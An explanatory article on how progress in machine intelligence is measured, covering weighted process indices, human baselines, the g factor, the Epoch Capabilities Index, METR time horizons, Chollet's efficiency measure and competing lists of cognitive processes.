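# Measuring progress in machine intelligence over a chosen set of cognitive processes

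## What it means to measure progress over a chosen set of processes

Measures of progress in machine intelligence estimate how far computer systems have advanced, from one date to another, in the kinds of thinking that people call intelligent. Researchers want these estimates to compare systems, and policymakers want them to write rules for systems whose abilities keep changing. Both lack an agreed list of what intelligence consists of. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) begins by admitting that nobody really knows what intelligence is. Legg later co-authored *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind framework for measuring progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for a machine with the breadth of human cognitive ability. The framework still disclaims any definitive account of cognition and offers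 its list as a starting point.

Researchers can still name parts of intelligence, such as storing information, inferring a rule, and attending to one thing among several. These functions, which intelligent behaviour draws on, are called cognitive processes. Burnell and colleagues find many useful tests of problem solving, perception and world knowledge, but large gaps in the tests for attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking). So researchers can name more of intelligence than they can currently test, and there may be parts they have not yet named.

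One way to measure progress is to choose a set of processes, test each of them, and report a result for that set only. Another is to watch for famous feats, such as a win at chess or on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Dowe and Hernandez Orallo (2012), in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, reject these feats as measures of progress because each is a specific task, however complex. For example, a program can play chess largely by brute-force search, which helps very little with understanding a story.

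### The general form of the measure

In its simplest form the result is a weighted sum:

I(t) = Σ wᵢ xᵢ(t), summed over every process i in the set S

The process set S lists the cognitive processes that the measure covers. The letter i stands for any one of them, and t for a date. The score xᵢ(t) shows how well a given system, or the best system available at date t, does on the tests of process i. All processes are scored on the same scale, such as 0 to 100. The weight wᵢ is how much process i counts toward the total I(t). If the weights add up to 1, the total stays on the same scale as the scores.

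Suppose that S contains only reasoning, memory and attention, with these invented numbers:

| Process | Weight | Score in 2024 | Score in 2026 | Contribution to the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 0.5 | 40 | 70 | 15 |
| Memory | 0.3 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Attention | 0.2 | 60 | 80 | 4 |
| Total | 1.0 | 38 | 57 | 19 |

The total for 2024 is 0.5 × 40 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.2 × 60 = 38, and the same calculation for 2026 gives 57. As long as the tests and weights stay fixed, the change in the total is the weighted sum of the changes in the scores, so the 19-point rise consists of 15 points from reasoning, 4 from attention and none from memory. Swapping the weights of reasoning and memory changes the totals to 34 and 47, a rise of 13 points instead of 19, even though the systems' scores are the same. Legg and Hutter call the weighting of different areas a fundamental problem, which they encounter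 in tests of people as well as in their own work on machines.

The single total is an index. It is a process-based index if each score comes from tests aimed at one cognitive process, and a task-based index if the scores are results on a collection of tasks, with no claim about the processes behind them. The list of separate scores (70, 20 and 80 for 2026) is a cognitive profile. The profile shows that the memory score has not changed in two years, which can't be seen from the total of 57. David Wechsler, whose intelligence tests became the standard for people, wanted a profile alongside the overall IQ score.

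*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scores AI systems in ten cognitive domains, each weighted at 10%. GPT-4, a large language model that OpenAI released in 2023, scores 27%, and its 2025 successor, GPT-5, scores 57%. The entries in the paper's table already include the weight, so GPT-5's 7% for on-the-spot reasoning means that it earned 70% of the credit available in that domain. The 30-point rise breaks down by domain, as in the toy example. Reasoning contributes 7 points, mathematics and auditory processing 6 each, visual processing 4, reading and writing together 4, working memory 2 and general knowledge 1. Both models score zero on long-term memory storage, and the scores for memory retrieval and speed did not change. These scores date from October 2025 and are included to illustrate the method, not as a guide to later systems.

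### What the figure is relative to

An index of this kind is a relative measure. It supports comparisons but, unlike a thermometer marked in kelvins, does not measure an absolute amount. Its value depends on the chosen processes, the group of people used for comparison, and the starting date.

In the toy example, removing reasoning from the set cuts the gain over the same two years from 19 points to 8. With memory and attention weighted at 0.6 and 0.4 (their old proportions), the index rises from 36 to 44. Published measures also leave some abilities out. Hendrycks and colleagues exclude motor skills and touch, because they want to measure the mind and not the quality of its sensors and actuators. They also exclude specialised know-how of economic value. As they point out, their 57% figure is therefore not a direct forecast of which jobs a system could do.

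A raw test score gets its meaning from comparison with other people's scores. When the French psychologist Alfred Binet devised the first modern intelligence test in 1905, he compared each child with others of the same age. Lewis Terman, who produced an English version at Stanford, found that the French age norms fitted American children badly and had to revise the test. A modern IQ score also gives a person's position within a group, whose average is set at 100. The equivalent for machines is a human baseline, the distribution of scores that a defined group of people gets on the same tests. Hendrycks and colleagues use the "well-educated adult" as their standard. Burnell and colleagues propose testing a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education and reporting the percentage of them that a system outperforms.

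The choice between such groups can determine whether a system meets the standard, since it might beat the median of all adults and still fall below the median of university graduates. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on how to adjudicate claims that a system has reached AGI, rates the standard in *A Definition of AGI* highly for stating its group precisely. It also concludes that the systems tested in 2025 fail that standard, because the definition requires a system to match the well-educated adult across the whole profile.

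A gain of 19 points since 2024 excludes earlier progress, so a measure that starts just after a burst of progress will show a smaller gain. The zero of a scale can also depend on the period covered. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) combines the results of 19 language models on five collections of test questions and rescales them so that the weakest model in the sample, Llama 2 70B Chat from July 2023, scores 0 and the strongest scores 100. GPT-4 scores 58 on this scale and 27% in the count by Hendrycks and colleagues. These numbers do not conflict, because the first compares GPT-4 with the weakest and strongest models in the sample, while the second compares it with an educated person. If the sample had included a weaker model from 2021, the zero would have moved and GPT-4's score would have risen even if its answers had stayed the same.

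Calls for a relative measure of intelligence date back to at least 1992, when W. L. Johnson published "Needed: A new test of intelligence" in the newsletter of a computing society's special interest group on AI. Legg and Hutter quote a passage from it at the start of their conclusion. Johnson wanted a definition of intelligence that would apply to machines as well as to humans or even dogs. He thought it would help to compare the intelligence of programs, instead of using an absolute criterion, because people could then assess "whether progress is being made".

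Legg and Hutter use the passage to show that the need exists, but they prefer an absolute measure. They argue that an IQ-type norm would keep shifting, because some machines could outperform others by many orders of magnitude and the population of machines changes all the time. They instead propose a formal definition that covers performance in every computable environment, though nobody can calculate its value exactly. The objection about shifting norms is strong against a scale like Krakauer's, whose endpoints are machines, but much weaker against a human baseline, because the abilities of adults change slowly. However, once a system outperforms everyone in the human sample, its percentile can rise no further.

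### Processes, abilities, tasks and benchmarks

A process goes on within one person or machine, while an ability, as psychologists who build tests use the word, is something in which people differ, and they infer it from differences in scores. Writers on intelligence often use the two terms interchangeably, but Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021), in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, keep them apart and try to explain the differences between people by the processes within each of them. If everyone in a sample could recognise a familiar face equally well, their scores would not vary, and a statistical study of those scores would find no such ability, even though the process was at work in all of them.

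A task is a piece of work with instructions and a scoring rule, such as repeating seven digits in reverse order. A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks or questions on which researchers run many systems to compare them. Almost any task draws on several processes. Someone who repeats digits in reverse has to hear, store, reorder and speak them, and a failure at any point can make the answer wrong. A low score therefore doesn't show which of these processes failed.

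A process can also be described at different levels. The vision researcher David Marr separated three levels of analysis, which the psychologist Keith Holyoak lists as computational theory, representation and algorithm, and hardware implementation. Two pocket calculators might always give the same products, even though one multiplies digit by digit and the other looks up the answer in a stored table. Both multiply at the level of computational theory, which concerns what a system achieves and why. They differ at the level of the algorithm, and they may also differ in their circuits. Holyoak says psychologists mostly work at the middle level.

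Burnell and colleagues place their framework at the top level. They describe what a system accomplishes and leave open how, so they can apply the same test to a person and to a machine of any design. Legg and Hutter take a similar position and accept that a gigantic table of stored answers would count as intelligent if it really could succeed across a wide range of environments. In both works, and wherever the word "process" appears without qualification, it means a function defined by its results.

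Solvers can get equal results through different processes. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) describes an experiment in which Rmus and colleagues gave thirty cognitive tasks to people and to AI agents. Measures of how the people and agents approached the tasks could tell them apart even on tasks where both performed equally well. The scores can still be accurate records of performance, but it is harder to infer from them how a system will do on problems unlike those in the test, because such inferences usually assume that the solver works as people do.

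### The positive manifold and the g factor

Later steps in building an index rely on a finding about people that psychologists call the positive manifold. Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, reported that scores on quite different mental tests correlate positively, so people who do better than average on one tend to do better than average on the others. Formally, a set of tests shows this pattern when the correlation between every pair of them is greater than zero. *Do Executive Attentional Processes Uniquely or Commonly Explain Psychometric g* (2021) counts it among the best-established findings in psychology. The pattern describes a population and cannot be seen in one person's scores. Krakauer also finds it in language models, where all 28 pairs among eight benchmarks correlate positively, from 0.42 to 0.96, but he warns against interpreting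 this the same way as the human result. Developers build each model to improve on earlier ones, so early models do badly at everything and late models do well at everything, which alone raises the correlations. The models also learn from overlapping text.

The g factor is the single statistical factor that accounts for most of the shared variation in a positive manifold. A common way to estimate it is to put all the tests on one scale and find the first principal component, the weighted sum of scores that varies most from person to person. If K tests all correlate with one another at r, this component captures (1 + (K − 1)r) / K of the total variation, so ten tests with correlations of 0.4 give 46%. That is within the 40 to 60% that Conway and colleagues report as typical of human intelligence tests. The formula for I(t) also gives a weighted sum, but the maker of an index may choose the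 weights for any reason, whereas the weights for g are calculated from the correlations in a particular population.

Psychologists agree much more about the existence of g as a statistic than about its cause. A 2021 review, *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*, reports that when a large group of people takes two different sets of diverse tests, the two resulting g factors correlate highly, so g does not depend on one particular test battery. The most common interpretation is that g reflects something real in each person, either a general ability or a general property of the brain, that raises or lowers every score. Conway and colleagues defend the opposite view, that g is a consequence of the correlations. They argue that each test draws on several processes and different tests share some of them, but no single process enters into every test. According to *Network Models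 for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, a 2017 paper, explanations of this type imply that the positive correlations would disappear if each test could measure a single attribute and nothing else. The disagreement matters when tests cover only some abilities. If a common cause lies behind all the scores, a few good tests also provide information about a person's other abilities. If the cause is overlap, they do so only to the extent that the tested and untested abilities share processes, and a machine's abilities may not share them in the way that people's do.

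Calculating I(t) for real systems first requires choosing between scores on whatever tasks are available and scores on tests that each target one process. If the scores are for processes, which ones belong in the set, and what evidence supports including them? How can a test isolate one process in both machines and people? Should strength in one process make up for weakness in another when the scores are combined? How much of a rise between two dates reflects better systems rather than easier tests or a change in the scale? Finally, what does a result over part of intelligence imply about the whole, and what would a set have to contain to be complete?

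## Building an index from tasks

A task-based index needs no list of processes, and there is plenty of material for one because machine learning researchers have compared their methods on shared benchmarks for decades. According to *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), the field built those benchmarks to show how useful a model is in some application, although some researchers hoped to measure general cognitive ability. Building an index from them is therefore a new use.

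### The EFF project

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, made an early attempt in 2017. Eckersley and Nasser's *Measuring the Progress of AI Research* is a public notebook, a document that combines text with runnable code, and it collects problems, datasets and results from the research literature. Eckersley wrote in *EFF Launches New AI Progress Measurement Project* that the aim was to find the ratio of hype to real progress. EFF also wanted to know which types of AI would soon need attention from lawyers and policymakers. The notebook split AI into subproblems, such as playing games, understanding a written passage, computer vision and writing computer programs, and tracked each on its own metrics. EFF took the figures from blog posts, review articles and websites that followed particular subfields, and from the original papers when those sources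 lacked them.

The project lasted less than a year. EFF now notes on the page for *Measuring the Progress of AI Research (Archived)* (2017) that the notebook has not been updated since 2017 and is kept for historical interest. The better-known AI Index began the same year, but much of what it tracked was activity around AI. Stanford News (2017) reported that its metrics included published papers, course enrolments, start-ups, job openings and media mentions, all of which could double without any AI system improving.

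EFF's notebook did record what systems could do, but it had a separate curve for every metric. If image recognition improves by 5 percentage points and reading comprehension by 20, the notebook offers no way to combine the two gains or to tell which was harder to achieve. Benchmarks also become saturated, meaning that the best systems score so close to the maximum that the benchmark can no longer measure progress. Researchers then move on to a harder benchmark with its own scale.

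### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, publishes an index designed to get round both problems. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) places models and benchmarks on a single scale, using a method that Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed. The method resembles item response theory, a statistical technique from educational testing that lets examiners compare students who sat different exams. Each model gets one number, its capability C. Each benchmark gets two, a difficulty D and a slope α. The score that a model should get on a benchmark is then

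score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

If capability equals difficulty, the exponent is zero and the expected score is 50%. A much weaker model scores close to 0% and a much stronger one close to 100%, so the curve is shaped like a stretched S. The slope is steep when the questions are all about equally hard, because a model that can answer one can answer most of them, and gradual when they range from easy to very hard.

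Nobody can observe C, D or α directly, so Ho and colleagues start every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, and a standard fitting program adjusts them all together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. The program doesn't use models' release dates or the computing power that went into them. The estimated capabilities still rise steadily with release date, which is a real result because nothing in the calculation forces it.

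Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four-fifths of the 6,802 possible scores were missing. Their program fits only the scores that exist, and it relies on models tested on several benchmarks to link one benchmark to another. For example, if one group of models was tested on an old benchmark and a middling one, and a later group on the middling one and a hard one, the middling benchmark connects the two groups, even though no model was tested on both the old benchmark and the hard one. To keep these links strong, Ho and colleagues dropped every model with scores on fewer than four benchmarks. The current rule, in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, is stricter and requires at least four scores between 10% and 90%, because scores near either end carry little information.

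Epoch AI's fitted difficulty is 145.4 for two benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI (a set of visual puzzles). The slope is 0.08 for WeirdML and 0.21 for ARC-AGI. A model with an ECI of 150 is 4.6 points above that difficulty, so its expected score on WeirdML is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.08 × 4.6)), or 59%. The same calculation with a slope of 0.21 gives 72% on ARC-AGI.

The formula also works backwards, which is how the index can compare models that share no benchmark. Imagine that model A has taken only WeirdML and scored 75%, while model B has taken only ARC-AGI and scored 50%. (The real index would want more scores from each.) B's capability must equal the difficulty of ARC-AGI, 145.4. For A, solving the equation for C gives

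C = D + ln(score / (1 − score)) / α = 145.4 + ln(3) / 0.08 ≈ 159.1

A is therefore almost 14 points ahead of B, and should score about 95% on the puzzles it has never seen. By the same arithmetic, a model at 167 should score 98.9% on ARC-AGI and one at 173 should score 99.7%. A few faulty questions could hide that difference, so the index needs a constant supply of harder tests.

New benchmarks have the opposite problem. When nearly every model scores close to zero on a test, the data hardly constrain where its curve will start to climb. Ho and colleagues think this causes their method to overestimate the difficulty of the newest tests.

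The equation does not determine the position or size of the scale. Adding 100 to every capability and difficulty changes no prediction, because only the difference C − D enters the formula. Halving them all and doubling every slope also changes nothing. Researchers therefore have to choose a scale. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which puts GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. For the public index, Epoch AI instead sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It has also replaced the original fitting procedure with a Bayesian one, which produces a range of plausible values for every model except those two.

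Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts GPT-4, from March 2023, at 125.8. A later Epoch AI table puts it at 126.2, with a 90% interval of 120.8 to 130.1. The two figures differ because each new batch of results requires refitting the whole statistical model, which can shift old values slightly. GPT-5, from August 2025, is at 150 by definition. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 167 in September 2026. In November, the blogger thezvi reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was at 173.4, with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon second at 169.8. On these figures, the frontier has risen about as far in the 15 months since GPT-5 as in the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

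To check how well a single number describes a whole system, Ho and colleagues used the fitted values to predict each benchmark score. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions explain an average of 81% of the variation. The errors vary by model family. Claude models do better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves working out where a photograph was taken, while Google's Gemini models tend to do the reverse. Epoch AI accepts that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field.

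The index also gives benchmarks implicit weights. If someone splits a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty and enters both, its influence roughly doubles, even though no model's abilities have changed. Ho and colleagues note this and add that their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. Anthropic has built an internal version with many benchmarks of its own. According to hugobowne's reference page *Epoch AI*, too few results connect the two collections to compare Anthropic's values with the public ones.

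### What a scale without a true zero allows

It is tempting to read 150 against 125 as "20% more intelligent". The numbers can't support this, because the zero of the scale is arbitrary, as it is on a Celsius thermometer. The values in Ho and colleagues' own table make the point. Stretching their scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet lands on 130 and GPT-5 on 150 gives:

| Scale | GPT-4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-5 | GPT-5 divided by GPT-4 | Second gap divided by first gap |
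|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande at 0 | 1.60 | 1.81 | 2.65 | 1.66 | 4 |
| Anchors at 130 and 150 | 125 | 130 | 150 | 1.20 | 4 |

Both rows describe the same fit to the same scores. GPT-5 is 66% higher than GPT-4 in one row and 20% higher in the other, and a scale with its zero at GPT-4 would make the ratio infinite. Comparisons between gaps do not change, so the step from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 is four times the step from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet on either scale.

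So it is legitimate to state differences between ECI scores and to compare those differences. For example, Epoch AI found that the top score has grown about 90% faster since April 2024 than in the two years before, which compares one rate of change with another. The ECI can't be used to give a percentage of general intelligence, because it has neither a true zero nor a maximum. Hendrycks and colleagues could give GPT-5 a score of 57% only because they wrote down a finite list and defined full marks on it as 100%.

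The differences between scores also depend on an assumption. Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as a rise from 140 to 150. A forum post, *General capability*, objects that the modelling assumptions dictate those equal intervals, as they do for IQ. The post is right about where the intervals come from. A 10-point rise always multiplies the odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor, about 2.2 on WeirdML and 8.2 on ARC-AGI. This gives "equal steps" an exact meaning, but only because the model uses an S-curve of this particular form. Stretching parts of the scale and changing the curve to match would predict every score just as well. It would keep the models in the same order but change the sizes of the gaps between them. A claim that one model is ahead of another therefore depends less on the choice of curve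 than a claim that progress has sped up by 90%.

### Measuring in human working time

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, avoids the arbitrary unit by measuring tasks in human working time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* ranks more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, by how long they take a human expert. For most tasks, METR pays professionals to attempt the task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs an AI agent on each task, usually six times, and fits an S-curve of the agent's chance of success against the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses 50%.

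GPT-5's 50% time horizon is about 2 hours and 17 minutes. This figure refers to how long tasks take human experts, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. GPT-5's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeds on about a third, always fails on another third, and gives mixed results on the rest.

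Time has a true zero, so ratios between time horizons are meaningful. A four-hour horizon represents twice as many hours of human work as a two-hour one, but this doesn't show that the system is twice as intelligent. The figure also applies to only one family of tasks. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, but at different absolute levels.

The measure also has an upper limit, because a curve can only be located with tasks on both sides of its midpoint, and most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) described even the organisation's enlarged collection as nearly saturated. METR has warned since May 2026, when it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Raising that limit requires writing tasks that take experts several days and paying experts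 to do them.

METR's figures provide an outside check on the method behind the ECI. Ho and colleagues fitted a line from estimated capability to the logarithm of the time horizon, using about 60% of the models that had both, and tested it on the rest, where it accounted for 85% of the variation. Of the 38 individual benchmarks, 18 had enough data for the same test, and their median was 62%. The combined index therefore contains information that a typical single benchmark lacks. The check is weaker than it looks, though, because both measures draw heavily on technical tasks, and newer models tend to do better on both.

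### Chollet's objection

François Chollet, then a software engineer at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that all such scores measure skill when they should measure intelligence. A system's skill at a task its developers know in advance depends on the knowledge they build into it, the training data they give it, and its own ability to handle situations that neither prepared it for. Chollet calls only the last of these intelligence. With enough built-in knowledge and training data, developers can make a system as skilled as they like. In the extreme case, a program that looks up stored answers could perform superbly at a task if its table covered nearly every situation, but it would fail as soon as the task changed. A rising score on known tasks may therefore reflect more built-in knowledge or training data rather than more intelligence.

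This contradicts Legg and Hutter, who were willing to call such a table intelligent. Chollet would ask how the table was filled.

He proposed to measure how efficiently a system turns what it has been given into new skill. His full formula averages over every task in a stated scope and over possible courses of training. Without the weights, the core of it for one task is

efficiency = generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

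Each quantity is a share of the information in the shortest program that solves the task. Priors are the share already in the system at the start, and experience is the share it picks up from training. Generalisation difficulty is the share that the best solution to the training examples leaves out and the system has to supply. In an invented example, two systems reach the same skill on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.6. The first began with priors of 0.1 and needed experience of 0.2. Dividing the difficulty by the sum of priors and experience gives an efficiency of 0.6 / 0.3 = 2. The second had priors of 0.4 and experience of 0.5, which gives about 0.67. They would score equally on a task index, but on Chollet's measure the first is three times as intelligent over that scope.

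Nobody can calculate these quantities for a real system, because there is no general way to find the shortest program that solves a task. Chollet therefore built a test meant to hold them constant. His Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, which later became the ARC-AGI series, consists of puzzles made of coloured grids. The solver sees a few examples of one grid turning into another, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles require only knowledge that people acquire very early, such as that objects persist and can be counted. Chollet kept some of the puzzles private so that developers could not train on them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the latest version replaces the grids with unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions.

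Chollet's measure still depends on a chosen scope of tasks and does not specify which cognitive processes to measure. He adds an account of how much prior knowledge and experience a system needed to acquire its skill.

The simplest answer to Chollet is that what an index should measure depends on its purpose. EFF wanted to know what would soon matter for law and safety, and a system that can break into a computer network is just as dangerous if its developers had to train it on a vast amount of data to give it that skill. For questions about the effects of AI, skill is the right thing to measure. Index builders who give this answer concede that their index doesn't measure intelligence in Chollet's sense, but this hardly weakens their position, since they speak of capabilities.

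Preparing a system separately for dozens of very different benchmarks is much harder than preparing it for one, so broad success is some evidence of a general ability. According to its *FAQ*, Epoch AI runs many of the tests itself and collects results from independent leaderboards, so that developers can't publish only their best scores. These precautions do not stop a developer from training towards the benchmarks, and Epoch AI admits that this can make the index overestimate some models. It cites some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, train towards benchmarks more aggressively. A broad index therefore protects against this only to the extent that it includes tests developers did not foresee.

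The last reply is that an index can include tasks that test how a system handles novelty. The ECI already includes ARC-AGI, so its score reflects part of what Chollet asks for. An index could also include a limited measure of his idea of efficiency. ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels in ARC-AGI-3. But that figure covers only what the system did during the test. It omits the earlier training, which belongs in the denominator of Chollet's formula, and developers rarely publish enough about their training data for others to measure it.

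### Tasks or processes

An index built from tasks has strong practical advantages. The scores already exist, the fitting takes a few seconds, and researchers can add a new benchmark as soon as enough models have taken it. Nobody has to settle what reasoning is, or whether a machine's memory resembles a person's. People may also care about a task for its own sake, such as fixing a fault in a program, so the result is useful even if it reveals nothing about the mind. Because the method links easy benchmarks to hard ones, it can track progress across a wider range than any single test could cover.

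A task index covers only what benchmark builders chose to test. An ability they all left out has no effect on the total, so the index can hide a major weakness. In late 2025, GPT-5 had the highest capability in Ho and colleagues' table of notable models, while Hendrycks and colleagues gave it zero for storing new long-term memories. Both results can be correct, but someone who wants to know why a system fails at a month-long project would learn more from the zero.

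Processes also offer a better basis for prediction, if the tests measure them. The ECI can predict a model's score on a benchmark it has not taken, but only once other models have taken that benchmark. For work that no benchmark covers, the index has no difficulty or slope to put into the formula. A profile of processes could still help if someone can say which processes the work requires, and some researchers have begun to label existing tasks by their cognitive demands for that purpose. However, the makers of a process-based index have to defend their list of processes and show that each test measures the process it is named after.

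## Choosing the set of processes

The makers of a process-based index can draw candidate processes from four main sources, each skewed towards some processes over others: tests designed for people, experimental research on the mind, job requirements, and the subfields of AI research.

Psychologists write batteries of tests to find differences between people, often for schools and clinics. A list of processes drawn from these batteries covers reading and mathematics heavily, and good tests already exist for everything on it. Experimental research also covers processes that nearly everyone shares, such as noticing a sudden noise, but few ready-made tests of these exist for machines. A list drawn from job requirements includes manual work and dealing with other people but leaves out abilities that employers don't pay for. A list of AI subfields reflects what researchers have chosen to work on,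 which tends to be problems where computers can already make some progress.

### Ten domains from tests of people

Hendrycks and colleagues took their ten domains from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which arranges human mental abilities in a hierarchy. General ability is at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing are below it, and many narrow abilities, such as finding a path through a maze by eye, are at the bottom. The theory is named after three psychologists. Raymond Cattell separated the ability to reason about new problems from accumulated knowledge, John Horn added further broad abilities, and John Carroll reanalysed more than 460 sets of test results for a 1993 book. Kevin McGrew, who later merged their work into a single model, co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*.

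All three relied on factor analysis, a method that looks for a few unobserved quantities, or factors, that would explain the correlations among many tests. Suppose that a large group of people takes three vocabulary tests and three puzzle tests. Any two tests of the same type correlate at 0.64, while a vocabulary test and a puzzle test correlate at only 0.32. A single factor can't produce both figures, but two factors can. If each test correlates at 0.8 with the factor for its own type, and the two factors correlate with each other at 0.5, then the expected correlations are

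same type: 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64

different types: 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.32

The two factors are candidates for broad abilities. They correlate at 0.5, which is the reason for placing a general factor above both. A finer analysis of many vocabulary tests might split the first factor into narrow abilities. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, psychologists have repeated this kind of analysis on diverse collections of tests for over a century, and CHC theory is mainly a synthesis of the results. In the late 1990s and the 2000s, publishers revised almost all the major individual intelligence tests to follow the theory, openly or implicitly.

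This history is good evidence that the broad abilities correspond to real differences between people. It also limits the theory to abilities that differ between people and that researchers have measured with several tests. Psychologists disagree about whether the list is complete.

Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the theory for machines. For example, they treat hallucination, the tendency of language models to state invented facts, as a failure of memory retrieval. Each of their domains is worth 10 points out of 100:

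| Domain | What earns the points | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture (2 each) | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Comprehension (3), writing (3), English usage (3), recognising letters and words (1) | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus (2 each) | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Inferring rules (4), deduction (2), understanding what others think (2), planning (1), adapting to feedback (1) | 0 | 7 |
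| Working memory | Holding and changing visual (4), written (2), auditory (2) and mixed (2) material | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning associations (4), the gist of stories and events (3), exact wording or layout (3) | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Producing ideas and words fluently (6), avoiding hallucinations (4) | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Perception (4), generating images and video (3), visual reasoning (2), scanning (1) | 0 | 4 |
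| Auditory processing | Speech recognition (4), quality of voice (3), speech sounds (1), rhythm (1), musical judgement (1) | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Ten simple tasks, such as reading, copying text and reacting to a signal (1 each) | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

The number of points each process gets within a domain is also a choice. Inferring a rule from examples is worth four times as many points as planning, although planning may matter more to someone who wants a system to run a long project.

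Hendrycks and colleagues leave out motor skills, touch, specialised know-how and the bodily abilities that Howard Gardner included in his theory of multiple intelligences. They also concede that their knowledge questions are selective and that their examples are in English and reflect a particular culture.

### Ten faculties from cognitive science

Burnell and colleagues drew on psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science, which use laboratory experiments, brain imaging, computer models and studies of patients. This evidence can distinguish processes that a statistical study of healthy people's scores might not. For example, some people with amnesia can learn a skill by practising it but struggle to remember new facts. This suggests that learning a skill and learning a fact involve different processes, and Burnell and colleagues list skill learning, which they call procedural learning,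 as a separate ability.

Their set has eight basic faculties and two composite ones, problem solving and social cognition, which combine several of the others. The table below matches each of the ten with its nearest equivalent in the set by Hendrycks and colleagues. The matches are approximate because the two teams divide cognition differently.

| Burnell and colleagues | What it covers | Nearest place in Hendrycks and colleagues |
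|---|---|---|
| Perception | Taking in images, sound and text | Visual processing, auditory processing, reading |
| Generation | Producing text, speech, movements, computer actions and internal thoughts | Writing, and voice within auditory processing |
| Attention | Focusing on what is relevant, ignoring distractions, noticing changes | No separate score |
| Learning | Acquiring concepts, associations, skills and languages | Long-term memory storage |
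| Memory | Keeping facts, events, skills and intentions, and discarding outdated information | General knowledge, memory storage, memory retrieval |
| Reasoning | Deduction, generalising from examples, finding the best explanation, analogy, calculation | On-the-spot reasoning, mathematics |
| Metacognition | Knowing one's own limits, judging how likely an answer is to be right, noticing errors | No separate score |
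| Executive functions | Setting goals, planning, suppressing habits, switching between tasks, working memory | Working memory, and planning within reasoning |
| Problem solving (composite) | New, mathematical, everyday and scientific problems | Reasoning, mathematics, common sense |
| Social cognition (composite) | Reading social cues, understanding what others think, cooperating, negotiating, persuading | No separate score |
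| Not in the set | | Speed |

The two sets differ most over memory. Three of the ten processes in the set by Hendrycks and colleagues concern memory (working memory, storage and retrieval), compared with one in the set by Burnell and colleagues. Separating storage from retrieval makes it easy to see when a system knows a great deal but can't add to its knowledge. Burnell and colleagues prefer to leave human distinctions such as short-term and long-term memory out of their list, because these refer to brain mechanisms that AI systems may not share. They put working memory under executive functions because they see it as coordinating memory, attention and sometimes reasoning. They separate learning (acquiring something new) from memory (keeping it), although they admit that the two are hard to separate in a test.

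Both sets include social cognition, but only Burnell and colleagues make it a separate category. Hendrycks and colleagues split it across three domains: empathy counts towards common sense, recognising emotion in faces towards visual processing, and understanding what other people believe or want towards reasoning. A system that was poor at all of these would lose a few points in each domain, and a reader of its ten scores would have trouble identifying social cognition as the common problem.

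Hendrycks and colleagues likewise don't score attention separately, though they mention the control of attention when they define reasoning and working memory. In their scores, a system that reasons well until irrelevant details distract it would look like one that reasons moderately well.

Only Hendrycks and colleagues treat speed as a separate domain. Burnell and colleagues accept that speed is partly cognitive, since a better strategy can solve a problem sooner, but they leave it out because it also depends on hardware and network connections. They recommend recording response times on every test instead.

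Burnell and colleagues leave out creativity because researchers disagree about how to define it and because judging the quality of original work is highly subjective. Some of what creativity requires, such as flexible thinking and knowledge of the world, is already in the set. The first version also omits touch, smell and the sense of temperature because their importance for intelligent behaviour is unclear. Propensities, meaning what a system tends to do rather than what it can do, are excluded too. A system's willingness to take risks, for example, matters greatly for safety but needs a different kind of test.

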